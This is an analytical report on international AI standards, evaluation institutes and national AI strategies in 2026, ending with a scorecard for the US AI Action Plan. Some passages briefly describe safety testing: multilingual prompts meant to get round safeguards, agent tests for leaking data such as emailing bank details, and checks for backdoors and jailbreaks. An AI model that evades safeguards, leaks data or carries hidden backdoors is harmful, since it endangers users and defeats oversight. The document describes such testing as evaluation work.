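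### China's 78 standards

China's market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance and security, and 49 are for sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

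The regulator didn't define "led". A country might claim to have led a standard because it proposed the standard, edited it or ran the working group, so three countries could each claim the same one. The count may also include unfinished work, because Xinhua describes one achievement as a "proposal" for a guideline on the risks of generative AI, which China developed with several other countries.

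The regulator also did not say how many AI standards international bodies had written or started in total, so the share is unknown. The 78 would be just over half of 150 standards but less than a tenth of 800. SC 42 had published only a few dozen standards by the end of 2025, so the 78 probably include drafts, or standards from other committees and the ITU.

An earlier target makes the figure look even stranger. Shenzhen Daily's *China to set 50 new standards* (2024) reports that Chinese agencies wanted the country to take part in more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. Leading 78 would be almost four times that number, and the target was only to take part. Officials may have set an easy target, or the two figures may count different things.

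China's totals for all subjects have similar problems. 24 Chasa's *Китай е ръководил изготвяне на 214 международни стандарта*, a Bulgarian news report, says that China led 214 ISO and IEC standards between January and August 2026. China also made 288 new proposals and took over the chair and secretariat of 14 technical committees, including one on landscapes made of artificial ice and snow, a role that gives it no influence over AI.

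The most important question is whether anyone outside China uses the 78 standards, since an international standard for smart water management, for example, could be followed only by Chinese utilities. The regulator published nothing about foreign use. Good evidence would include foreign laws and tenders that cite the standards, and foreign companies that pay for certification.

China also adopts international standards. Its regulator reported in February 2026 that the country had converted 88.9% of them into domestic standards, according to China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). If that is right, Chinese companies follow many rules that other countries helped to write.

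### What happened with 5G

People gave similar warnings about 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *How the West could win a technological ‘shadow war’ with China* (2020) described a hidden struggle inside the ITU to make Chinese technology the global standard. The ITU set the overall requirements for 5G, but most of the detailed specifications came from 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations in which companies do the technical work.

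In 2016, 3GPP had to choose a method for correcting transmission errors. Huawei supported polar codes, and the American company Qualcomm supported LDPC. The engineers chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the network's control signals. Lenovo, another Chinese company, backed LDPC in one of the votes and later faced public anger at home for it. Chinese companies evidently didn't always vote as a bloc, though the backlash against Lenovo gave them a reason to.

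A company whose patented technology becomes part of a standard gets a head start and can collect royalties (Carnegie Endowment 2023). Huawei helped write the 5G standard and gained both advantages, but in 2020 Britain still ordered its phone companies, on security grounds, to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

China holds many posts at the ITU, but this hasn't guaranteed success for Chinese proposals. In 2019 Huawei brought the ITU a proposal to redesign the internet's basic protocols, known as "New IP". Western governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt it.

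Standards are also less decisive for AI than for 5G. A phone is useless unless it follows the same standard as the network, whereas two hospitals can test their AI software by different methods without causing each other trouble. AI agents are more like phones, because an agent from one company has to prove its identity to another company's system. In July 2026 the ITU started a group on verifying agents' identity, with support from a coalition that includes Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and Korean governments. NIST is working on the same problem in the United States. Whoever gets banks and software companies to adopt its method will gain more than it would from adding another standard to its total.

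### Is China winning?

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the US government is ceding influence over international standards. They report that Chinese authorities made 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, and that Chinese organisations tried to lead the development of 285 standards. They acknowledge a debate over whether such figures reflect skill or an effort to maximise volume.

*What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, a 2023 Carnegie study, is more sceptical of the alarm. It records that China belonged to 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 about fifteen years later. The increase is large, but one would expect a country whose economy grew as fast as China's to join more committees.

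Wong and Fedasiuk's stronger argument is that China's exports could spread its rules. Since 2017, Chinese companies have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. A ministry with cheap Chinese equipment and Chinese advisers may copy Chinese rules because it's convenient. American developers would then have to build a separate version of their model for that country, censor their existing one, or leave the market.

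The sum averages about $208 million per country over roughly nine years, which could matter a lot to a small ministry but not to a large economy. The argument also depends on other countries adopting rules such as China's limits on training data, but Wong and Fedasiuk don't name any country that has done so. Their closest examples are an announcement of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and efforts to translate Chinese standards as a reference for Southeast Asia.

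ITU standard F.748.44 may be better evidence for their view. Adopted in March 2025, it is a method for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products. According to Stokel-Walker, its supporters are now turning it into a global testing system, with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leading the work. This think tank's domestic benchmark scores models on "sensitive politics". A country with no evaluation institute could find such a system very useful, and might also accept its definition of a good model. Officials should check the list of tasks for political ones before writing the system into a tender.

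China is clearly among the most active countries in these bodies. There is much less evidence that its activity has changed how foreign companies build or test AI, so it is too early to say that China is winning. It could gain that influence if Western experts stay away. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity group, complained in July that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have planned it".

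### Two rival groupings

*China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2026. WAICO aims to promote open-source collaboration, narrow digital divides and make AI safe and accessible. China's original 2025 proposal also included aligning members' technical standards, which could mean agreeing on which existing standards to adopt.

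The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI, according to EU Tech Loop's *Competing for AI influence*. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by July, and its projects are mostly physical, including faster passage for shipments through the Panama Canal and a manufacturing hub in the Philippines. In June, 35 countries also signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity, a political statement, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

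So far, neither grouping writes technical rules. Pax Silica would be a poor place to write them, because under trade law a standards body counts as international only if it is open to every WTO member. The groupings could still affect standards through what their members buy.

Signing up doesn't commit a country to buying anything. Omran Sharaf, a United Arab Emirates assistant foreign minister in Washington for the Pax Silica event, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration". The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models has also hurt the American offer. Zweifel-Keegan notes that 78 companies had applied to the Commerce Department's AI export programme, but cites a Politico report in which industry executives doubted it would increase foreign sales much.

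The number of signatories is therefore a weak measure of success. A better sign for WAICO would be members' regulators accepting one another's test results. For Pax Silica, it would be tenders in member countries that cite American standards, as the White House's export plan intends.

### The network of evaluation institutes

The most practical cooperation takes place among the evaluation institutes. They set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists its ten members, which include Kenya and Singapore but not China. Dropping "safety" probably made it easier for the United States to stay, since it had already dropped the word from its own institute's name.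 The new name also fits the members' joint work, which is to develop measurement methods rather than decide which models are safe.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, had a multilingual part and a cybersecurity part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports the multilingual results.

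Singapore's institute led that part of the exercise. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. An AI judge and human reviewers both assessed the answers.

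The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability, compared with the human reviewers, also varied. An institute that tested only in English and trusted an AI judge could therefore have missed weak safeguards in another language and scored answers incorrectly.

The participants also learned that good translation requires more than fluent speakers. A literal Kiswahili translation of a prompt about an American bank fraud, for example, might make no sense in Kenya. If the model then gave a useless answer because it misunderstood the prompt, testers could think it was being cautious. The report recommends adapting prompts to the local culture and giving human reviewers clearer instructions.

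The exercise was useful mainly for its lessons on method. The models were not the most capable of their time, and most of the prompts were ordinary harmful requests, so the results reveal little about weapons or serious cyberattacks.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The participants translated the tasks from English into eight languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the agent could choose among several tools and was told to plan before using them. AI judges received the full record of its actions and reasoning as well as its final answer. The full record matters because an agent can give a harmless final answer after emailing someone's bank details to a stranger.

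The United States did not take part in the third exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later exercise, so the network published three within nine months and then none for sixteen. The network's July 2026 guide to best practice is helpful, but it is easier for members to agree on a document than to get the same result from the same test.

The study also recorded who designed each test and who ran the models. This matters because an institute that only translates prompts learns much less than one that runs the whole evaluation. The network will have succeeded when two members can test the same model separately and get scores that agree within their margins of error. Britain and the United States have at least tested Kimi K3 together, but doing the same with Kenya or Korea would be better evidence that the method works in other countries.

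### Paris and the United Nations

Nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Canada, committed on 9 November 2026 to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text is in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

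The declaration's most useful promise is to publish the non-sensitive findings of evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. Anyone will be able to check whether this has happened. A good start would be results from two institutes on the same model, including the number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards. The declaration has no deadline, so the signatories can delay for a long time without formally breaking the promise.

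The UN's July dialogue in Geneva produced no binding rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. After the dialogue, the UN launched the AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Amazon. The commission will work on access, trust and digital divides but can't make rules.

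Neither the American nor the Chinese government is on the commission, and critics complained in an open letter that it has no members from civil society or universities. One way to judge the commission before the next dialogue, in 2027, is to check whether any country without an evaluation institute has gained a practical way to test the models it buys.

### American and Chinese officials

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington was slower to comment.

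American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society calls the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of US president. Asia Society blames their collapse mainly on the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them.

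Both sides still have this problem. CAISI knows how to test models but can't make promises about them. China's foreign ministry can negotiate, but has no power over the agencies that regulate AI and can't assess a model itself. The China AI Safety and Development Association does no testing of its own.

Officials from the two countries began a week of AI safety talks on 21 September, the same month as the presidents' second summit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). The talks have not led to a published agreement on testing. In December, Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford University, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the two countries had made only weak attempts to cooperate on safety and that mistrust overshadowed their talks.

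Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because both governments recognise them and neither wants such knowledge to spread. American laboratories have been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Cybersecurity is a harder place to begin, given American complaints about Chinese hacking and distillation.

Access to models is another obstacle. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, which people in Washington can read as a request for American technology. Open-weight models are a partial solution. Each side could test the same downloadable model, such as Kimi K3, on an agreed set of harmless questions that require similar skills to dangerous ones, and then compare scores. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or test. If the talks are working, the two sides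 should be able to do this within a year. Naming technical contacts and agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would be even easier first steps.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

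- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

No other government has yet agreed to this British proposal. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

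The G20 works by consensus, so one member can block or weaken a text. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, reports that few people know what form the compact will take, and that Britain will probably avoid a big move in Miami. A source familiar with the discussions described a "coalition of the willing" instead. That would be much easier to form, but without the United States and China, it would leave out the governments of the countries where companies build most frontier models.

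In October, Britain renewed an agreement with Canada that covers technical standards, possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). On 3 December, Britain's AI minister promised to develop standards with India as well, according to ANI's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*.

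The technical difficulty may be as great as the diplomatic one. In the letter behind Burnham's warning, UK AISI wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A standard for human control needs a test of whether humans have control, and nobody has a good one for such systems. UK AISI seems to recognise this. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with developers on best practice that could "later inform" formal standards, and says the institute does not want to impose requirements.

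Incident reporting is probably the best part of the compact to settle first. Governments could define a serious incident, such as a model breaking into an outside company's network, and require developers to report it within a few days. By 2028 they could compare the reports with incidents that journalists and victims had found. They would have no comparable way to check a general promise that humans will remain in control.

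### OpenAI's call for American leadership

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Building standards for the next phase of AI* that the United States lead the development of global technical standards for frontier AI. The company is especially concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. It said a fully autonomous version is "not happening today", according to ANI's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*.

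Under the proposal, governments would create a mechanism to keep national and international standards compatible. They would also agree on common ways to measure automation inside AI companies and to report incidents. Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) adds that the standards would not be licences, that each country would decide whether to put them into law, and that the American centre would coordinate the existing institutes.

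Common measurements of AI's role in AI research would be valuable. Anthropic has said that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own systems, but a company could reach that figure while people still made every important research decision. A company whose AI wrote half its code and also chose most of its experiments would be closer to recursive self-improvement. A good standard would require companies to report both how much code AI writes and how many research decisions it makes.

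OpenAI has an obvious interest in the plan, since it would help write the voluntary standards, and following one set of them would cost it less than complying with many national laws. This doesn't make the plan wrong, but governments should make sure that people outside the companies choose the measurements. The choice of coordinator is a bigger weakness. The White House halted the American centre's public reports in June, so other countries have little reason to trust the centre to circulate findings that embarrass American companies. Beijing would be even harder to persuade. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September that AI development be slowed, Chinese state media dismissed the idea as a disguised attempt to hold China back, according to Exame.

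OpenAI did not need any government's agreement to publish its proposal. Earlier that month, the company also pledged to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". An early sign of progress would be two rival companies publishing figures on research automation that use the same definitions.

Trager would rather create a new international body for AI standards, modelled on the boards that oversee global finance. The best-known example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, can't bind any country, but its members put the agreed rules into their own laws, partly because regulators elsewhere would otherwise treat their banks with suspicion. An AI body would need similar pressure. For instance, governments could refuse to buy models from developers that had not run the agreed tests, which would give even developers in non-member countries a reason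 to run them.

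## How analysts judge national strategies

Analysts judge a national AI strategy in five main ways: they rank countries on an index, compare the texts of strategies, check whether officials kept their promises, compare the institutions that carry out the strategies, or reconstruct what happened in a crisis. The results often conflict. China ranks eighth on one well-known index and second on another, and neither rank is much of a guide to how well the country tests its models.

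### Readiness indexes

The consultancy Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, whose 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim et al., 2026) scores 195 countries on how far their governments can "harness AI to benefit the public". Its 69 indicators fall under six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. No pillar is specifically about standards or testing. The governance pillar mainly covers principles and how governments promote them, and the resilience pillar includes preparing for new security risks. A country could probably score well on both without having tested a frontier model.

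The United States ranked first, France second and the United Kingdom third. China scored higher than the United States on governance, 91.14 to 82.50, but this does not show that Chinese evaluations are better. China's weakest pillar was public sector adoption, where it scored 49.02 and the United States scored 92.87. Iida and colleagues think China's true position is higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. Some of that low score may reflect secrecy rather than a lack of adoption.

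The ranks also depend heavily on how the pillars are weighted. The 2024 edition weighted every pillar equally, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, but the 2025 ranks don't follow a simple average. Denmark's six pillar scores average 80.0 and Germany's 78.6, yet Denmark ranks 11th and Germany sixth. With equal weights, Denmark would rank fifth and China 12th.

Changes in rank over time are just as hard to interpret. China rose from 23rd to eighth in a year, but Oxford Insights had changed its research question and replaced three pillars with six. It also corrected its figures. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported China in sixth place and South Korea in eighth, but the version of the index published the following month had China eighth and South Korea fifth.

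Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool comes closer to measuring the size of a country's AI industry and research. It has 42 indicators in eight categories, including journal articles, private investment and AI laws passed, and a panel of experts sets the weights, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The United States scores 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59 in the latest results, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Smaller countries such as Singapore do better when the tool counts per head, as *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) explains.

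Users can also change the weights, a feature that Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* presents as unique among national AI indexes. This is useful because a minister can check whether a high rank holds under different priorities. But changing the weights can't add information that nobody collected. A count of AI laws, for example, doesn't distinguish a law that requires a good safety test from one that requires a useless test.

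Indexes built on surveys also depend on governments answering them. The 2025 Digital Government Index has no data for the United States or Germany because neither took part, according to OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. An index's method is worth checking before using it, and Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) is a useful guide to how the main ones choose, group and weight their indicators.

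### Texts and promises

Comparing policy documents can reveal agreement that is not apparent in speeches. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, examines documents from US states, the EU, China and the United Arab Emirates. It found a "shared instinct" that someone should test models for the gravest dangers before release.

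California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are laws, while the frameworks of Shanghai AI Laboratory and G42, an Emirati company, are commitments that the organisations wrote themselves and could rewrite at any time. An analyst who lists all four under "requires testing" will overstate how much testing is mandatory.

Tracking promises gets closer to what governments do. But British ministers were assessing their own work when they counted 38 of their plan's 50 recommendations as met, and in a simple count, asking regulators for an annual report counts as much as expanding UK AISI. An outside body is a more credible judge. OECD (2026) has published an index that governments can use to track their progress on its Recommendation on AI, a set of agreed principles. Because the index combines many indicators, though, a country's score could rise while the country ignores a principle that a particular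 reader cares about.

A government can also fulfill every commitment in a plan that omits the main problem. The American plan recommended testing frontier models but had no procedure for deciding what to do if one proved dangerous.

### Institutions and crises

Studies of institutional capacity compare who has the staff, money, access and authority to act. Asia Society calls its main finding about the United States and China the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, decisions often fall to people who lack the expertise to evaluate a model, rather than to those who know most about testing. Asia Society lists nine American bodies with something to contribute, from CAISI to the State Department, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions.

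Such comparisons go out of date quickly. In June 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest described the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI, in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*. That same month, the American institute became CAISI, which has since lost two directors and its freedom to publish. Budgets and organisation charts also don't show informal influence, such as the access UK AISI gains from having a leader who also advises the prime minister.

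Analysts can learn some of this from a crisis by reconstructing what officials knew on each day, who advised them, who decided and what evidence they used. The events of 2026 suit this method because American policy changed so fast. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, called CAISI's May testing agreements a striking turn for a government that had promised light-touch regulation. Within six weeks the Commerce Department had put export controls on Anthropic's models.

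Transformer's account of that decision, in which CAISI's evaluations had little apparent influence, is more revealing than any index score. But such accounts depend on insiders, who may exaggerate their own part or blame a rival. They also focus on crises, which are an unrepresentative sample of a government's work. If testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it before it causes a crisis, nobody writes an account of it.

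### Three assessments from 2026

In September 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared the American and Chinese approaches ahead of a summit between the two presidents. According to Exame (2026), its main argument is that China offers other countries a part in writing the rules, through its new organisation WAICO, while the United States mostly offers capital, infrastructure and a place in its supply chains. CSIS thinks this difference could give Beijing an institutional advantage. It also notes that countries need not choose between the two, since Kazakhstan has joined both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica.

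In the CSIS study, five of the ten Chinese frontier models released in 2026 came with published safety evaluations. That share is far higher than in SemiAnalysis's count, where under 4% of Chinese companies' releases had published results. Both figures can be right, because companies release many minor models for each important one. But the CSIS count includes only ten models, so a single disputed case would change the share by ten percentage points. The figure would also be more useful beside an American count made by the same rules.

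The number of evaluations published is also a limited measure of safety. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies, reported that its reviewers praised several practices that Chinese regulation requires, including content labelling and incident reporting. A count of published evaluations would miss these. American companies publish more, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Whether a country looks ahead or behind can therefore depend on whether the analyst counts reports or binding duties.

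A month earlier, the London think tank Chatham House had been more reluctant to pick a leader. Its *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that it is hard to say which country has the better strategy because they are running "very different races". China is spreading cheap models that anyone can download, and Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded nearly a billion times. The United States relies mainly on closed models, partly for security as its companies pursue more powerful AI.

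CSIS puts more weight on what WAICO offers its members, while Chatham House thinks Beijing's bid to lead on governance would gain little support without impressive models. Events may soon test these explanations, since Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed whether to stop foreigners from downloading some companies' model weights. If countries keep joining WAICO after such a ban, they probably value a say in governance for its own sake, whereas fading interest would suggest that the models were the main attraction.

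Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would judge governments mainly on institutional reform and society's resilience, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what models can do. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so a strategy can't rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

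On this view, a country has a poor strategy if its hospitals take months to repair their software, even if its evaluation institute is excellent. That seems right, and it corrects specialists' tendency to judge a plan by its tests. But the essay sets out an agenda for a new research organisation, so it doesn't score any country, and resilience is even harder to measure than a model's hacking ability. Testing and resilience also support each other, since a hospital can repair its software in time only if someone has warned it what new models can do.

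### Facts and goals

Some of these disagreements are about facts, so better evidence could settle them. For example, analysts disagree about whether Washington and Beijing could check each other's promises. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that "we can't verify" Chinese commitments on AI, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). CSIS agrees that no established verification method exists today, but thinks that monitoring computing workloads and checking the integrity of models could become the basis of one. Two friendly governments could test this by having one hide a training run and the other's inspectors look for it.

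Other disagreements would remain even after a successful experiment. President Trump has said that the country that leads in AI "wins". Someone who puts leadership first may reject a limit even if inspectors could verify it perfectly, while someone who is more afraid of losing control of AI may accept a limit that inspectors can only partly verify.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with their opponents about both facts and goals. They disagree about whether slow organisations will hold back the effects of very capable AI, and the speed at which hospitals and courts adopt it will provide evidence on this factual question. They also differ on goals, specifically whether existing professions deserve protection for their own sake.

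The Trump-Xi summit on 24 September produced little on AI beyond a channel for flagging incidents, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* CSIS had hoped for common definitions, including of an advanced model, according to Ekonomist's Turkish report *ABD-Çin hattında kırmızı çizgi yapay zeka*. Supporters of cooperation can call the outcome a first step and sceptics can call it a failure, because they began with different hopes. A fairer test would be how often officials use the channel and how quickly the other side answers.

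### Scoring the American plan

The table shows whether the AI Action Plan's main recommendations on evaluations and standards had been carried out as of early December 2026. "Unproven" means the action may have happened, but public evidence does not establish that it did.

| Recommendation | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish NIST guidelines to help agencies test AI | Partly done | Drafts on benchmarks in January 2026 and on building new tests in August |
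| Hold CAISI meetings on methods twice a year | Unproven | A taskforce connects government specialists; dated agendas would settle it |
| Have regulators "explore" using evaluations to apply the law | Unproven | The plan set no end point |
| Test frontier models for national security risks | Done | More than 40 CAISI evaluations by May 2026; agreements with five developers |
| Test Chinese models for censorship and publish "as appropriate" | Done | Political scores in two reports in 2025, but none in the next three |
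| Look for backdoors in rivals' models and track their use | Partly done | Public tests of hijacking and jailbreaks; no proven backdoor |
| Develop standards for fields such as healthcare, and measure productivity | Partly done | Industry meetings planned from April 2026; no dates for guidelines |
| Write standards for high-security data centres | Unproven | A published draft would settle it |
| Assemble export packages that include standards | Partly done | 78 companies applied to the export programme |
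| Promote American approaches in international bodies | Partly done | A standards initiative for AI agents, but no influential minister at the UN's July dialogue |

Two recommendations are done, five are partly done and three are unproven. If each partly done recommendation counts as half a point, the plan scores 4.5 out of 10, or 45%. Leaving out the unproven ones raises the score to 64% (4.5 ÷ 7). Both scores are defensible, and a White House official would presumably cite 64% and an opponent 45%.

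None of the plan's recommendations has clearly failed, partly because their wording makes failure difficult. An agency that held one meeting about using evaluations could say it had explored the idea. An official who published nothing could say publication wasn't appropriate. A strategy with firm dates would probably get a worse score for the same work, so analysts shouldn't compare completion rates between countries without also comparing how demanding the promises were.

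These marks measure outputs, and the plan's best result becomes doubtful when judged by its influence on decisions. Tests seem to have had more influence on how the restrictions on Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 ended than on how they began. That is some success, but much less than one would expect from "more than 40 evaluations".

It is even harder to say whether the plan has reduced risk, because CAISI gave no examples of the product improvements it credited to its agreements. The July attack on Hugging Face doesn't prove that the plan failed, because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without the plan.

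Convincing evidence would be a list of serious flaws that CAISI found, with the dates developers repaired them and a later test showing that the repairs worked. The June order may eventually supply another kind of evidence. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that the order also directs agencies to harden critical infrastructure. Analysts could therefore compare how long hospitals and power companies took to repair known flaws before and after the order. Until such figures exist, the fair verdict on risk is "unknown", even if officials complete every item in the table.

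### Questions to ask of any strategy

- **Does each promise have an owner, a budget and a date?** Compare the plan with the money that the legislature has actually appropriated.
- **Who decided that a promise was kept?** Read the government's progress report beside one from an auditor, a parliamentary committee or an outside researcher, and look for the document or service that each "completed" action was supposed to produce.
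- **Which decision changed because of a test?** Look for written reasons when officials restrict or clear a model, and for flaws credited to the institute in the documents that developers publish with new models.
- **Has the institute published anything its own government or companies would dislike?** Go through its reports for the past year and note whose models they criticise.
- **Does anyone use the standards?** Search laws, public tenders and certification registers, including foreign ones.
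- **Would the country's rank survive different weights?** Oxford Insights lets anyone download its data, and Stanford's tool lets users change the weights on screen.
- **What happened the last time a model caused alarm?** Build a timeline from official orders, company statements and court records, and check whether the people who had tested the model were consulted before the decision or after it.
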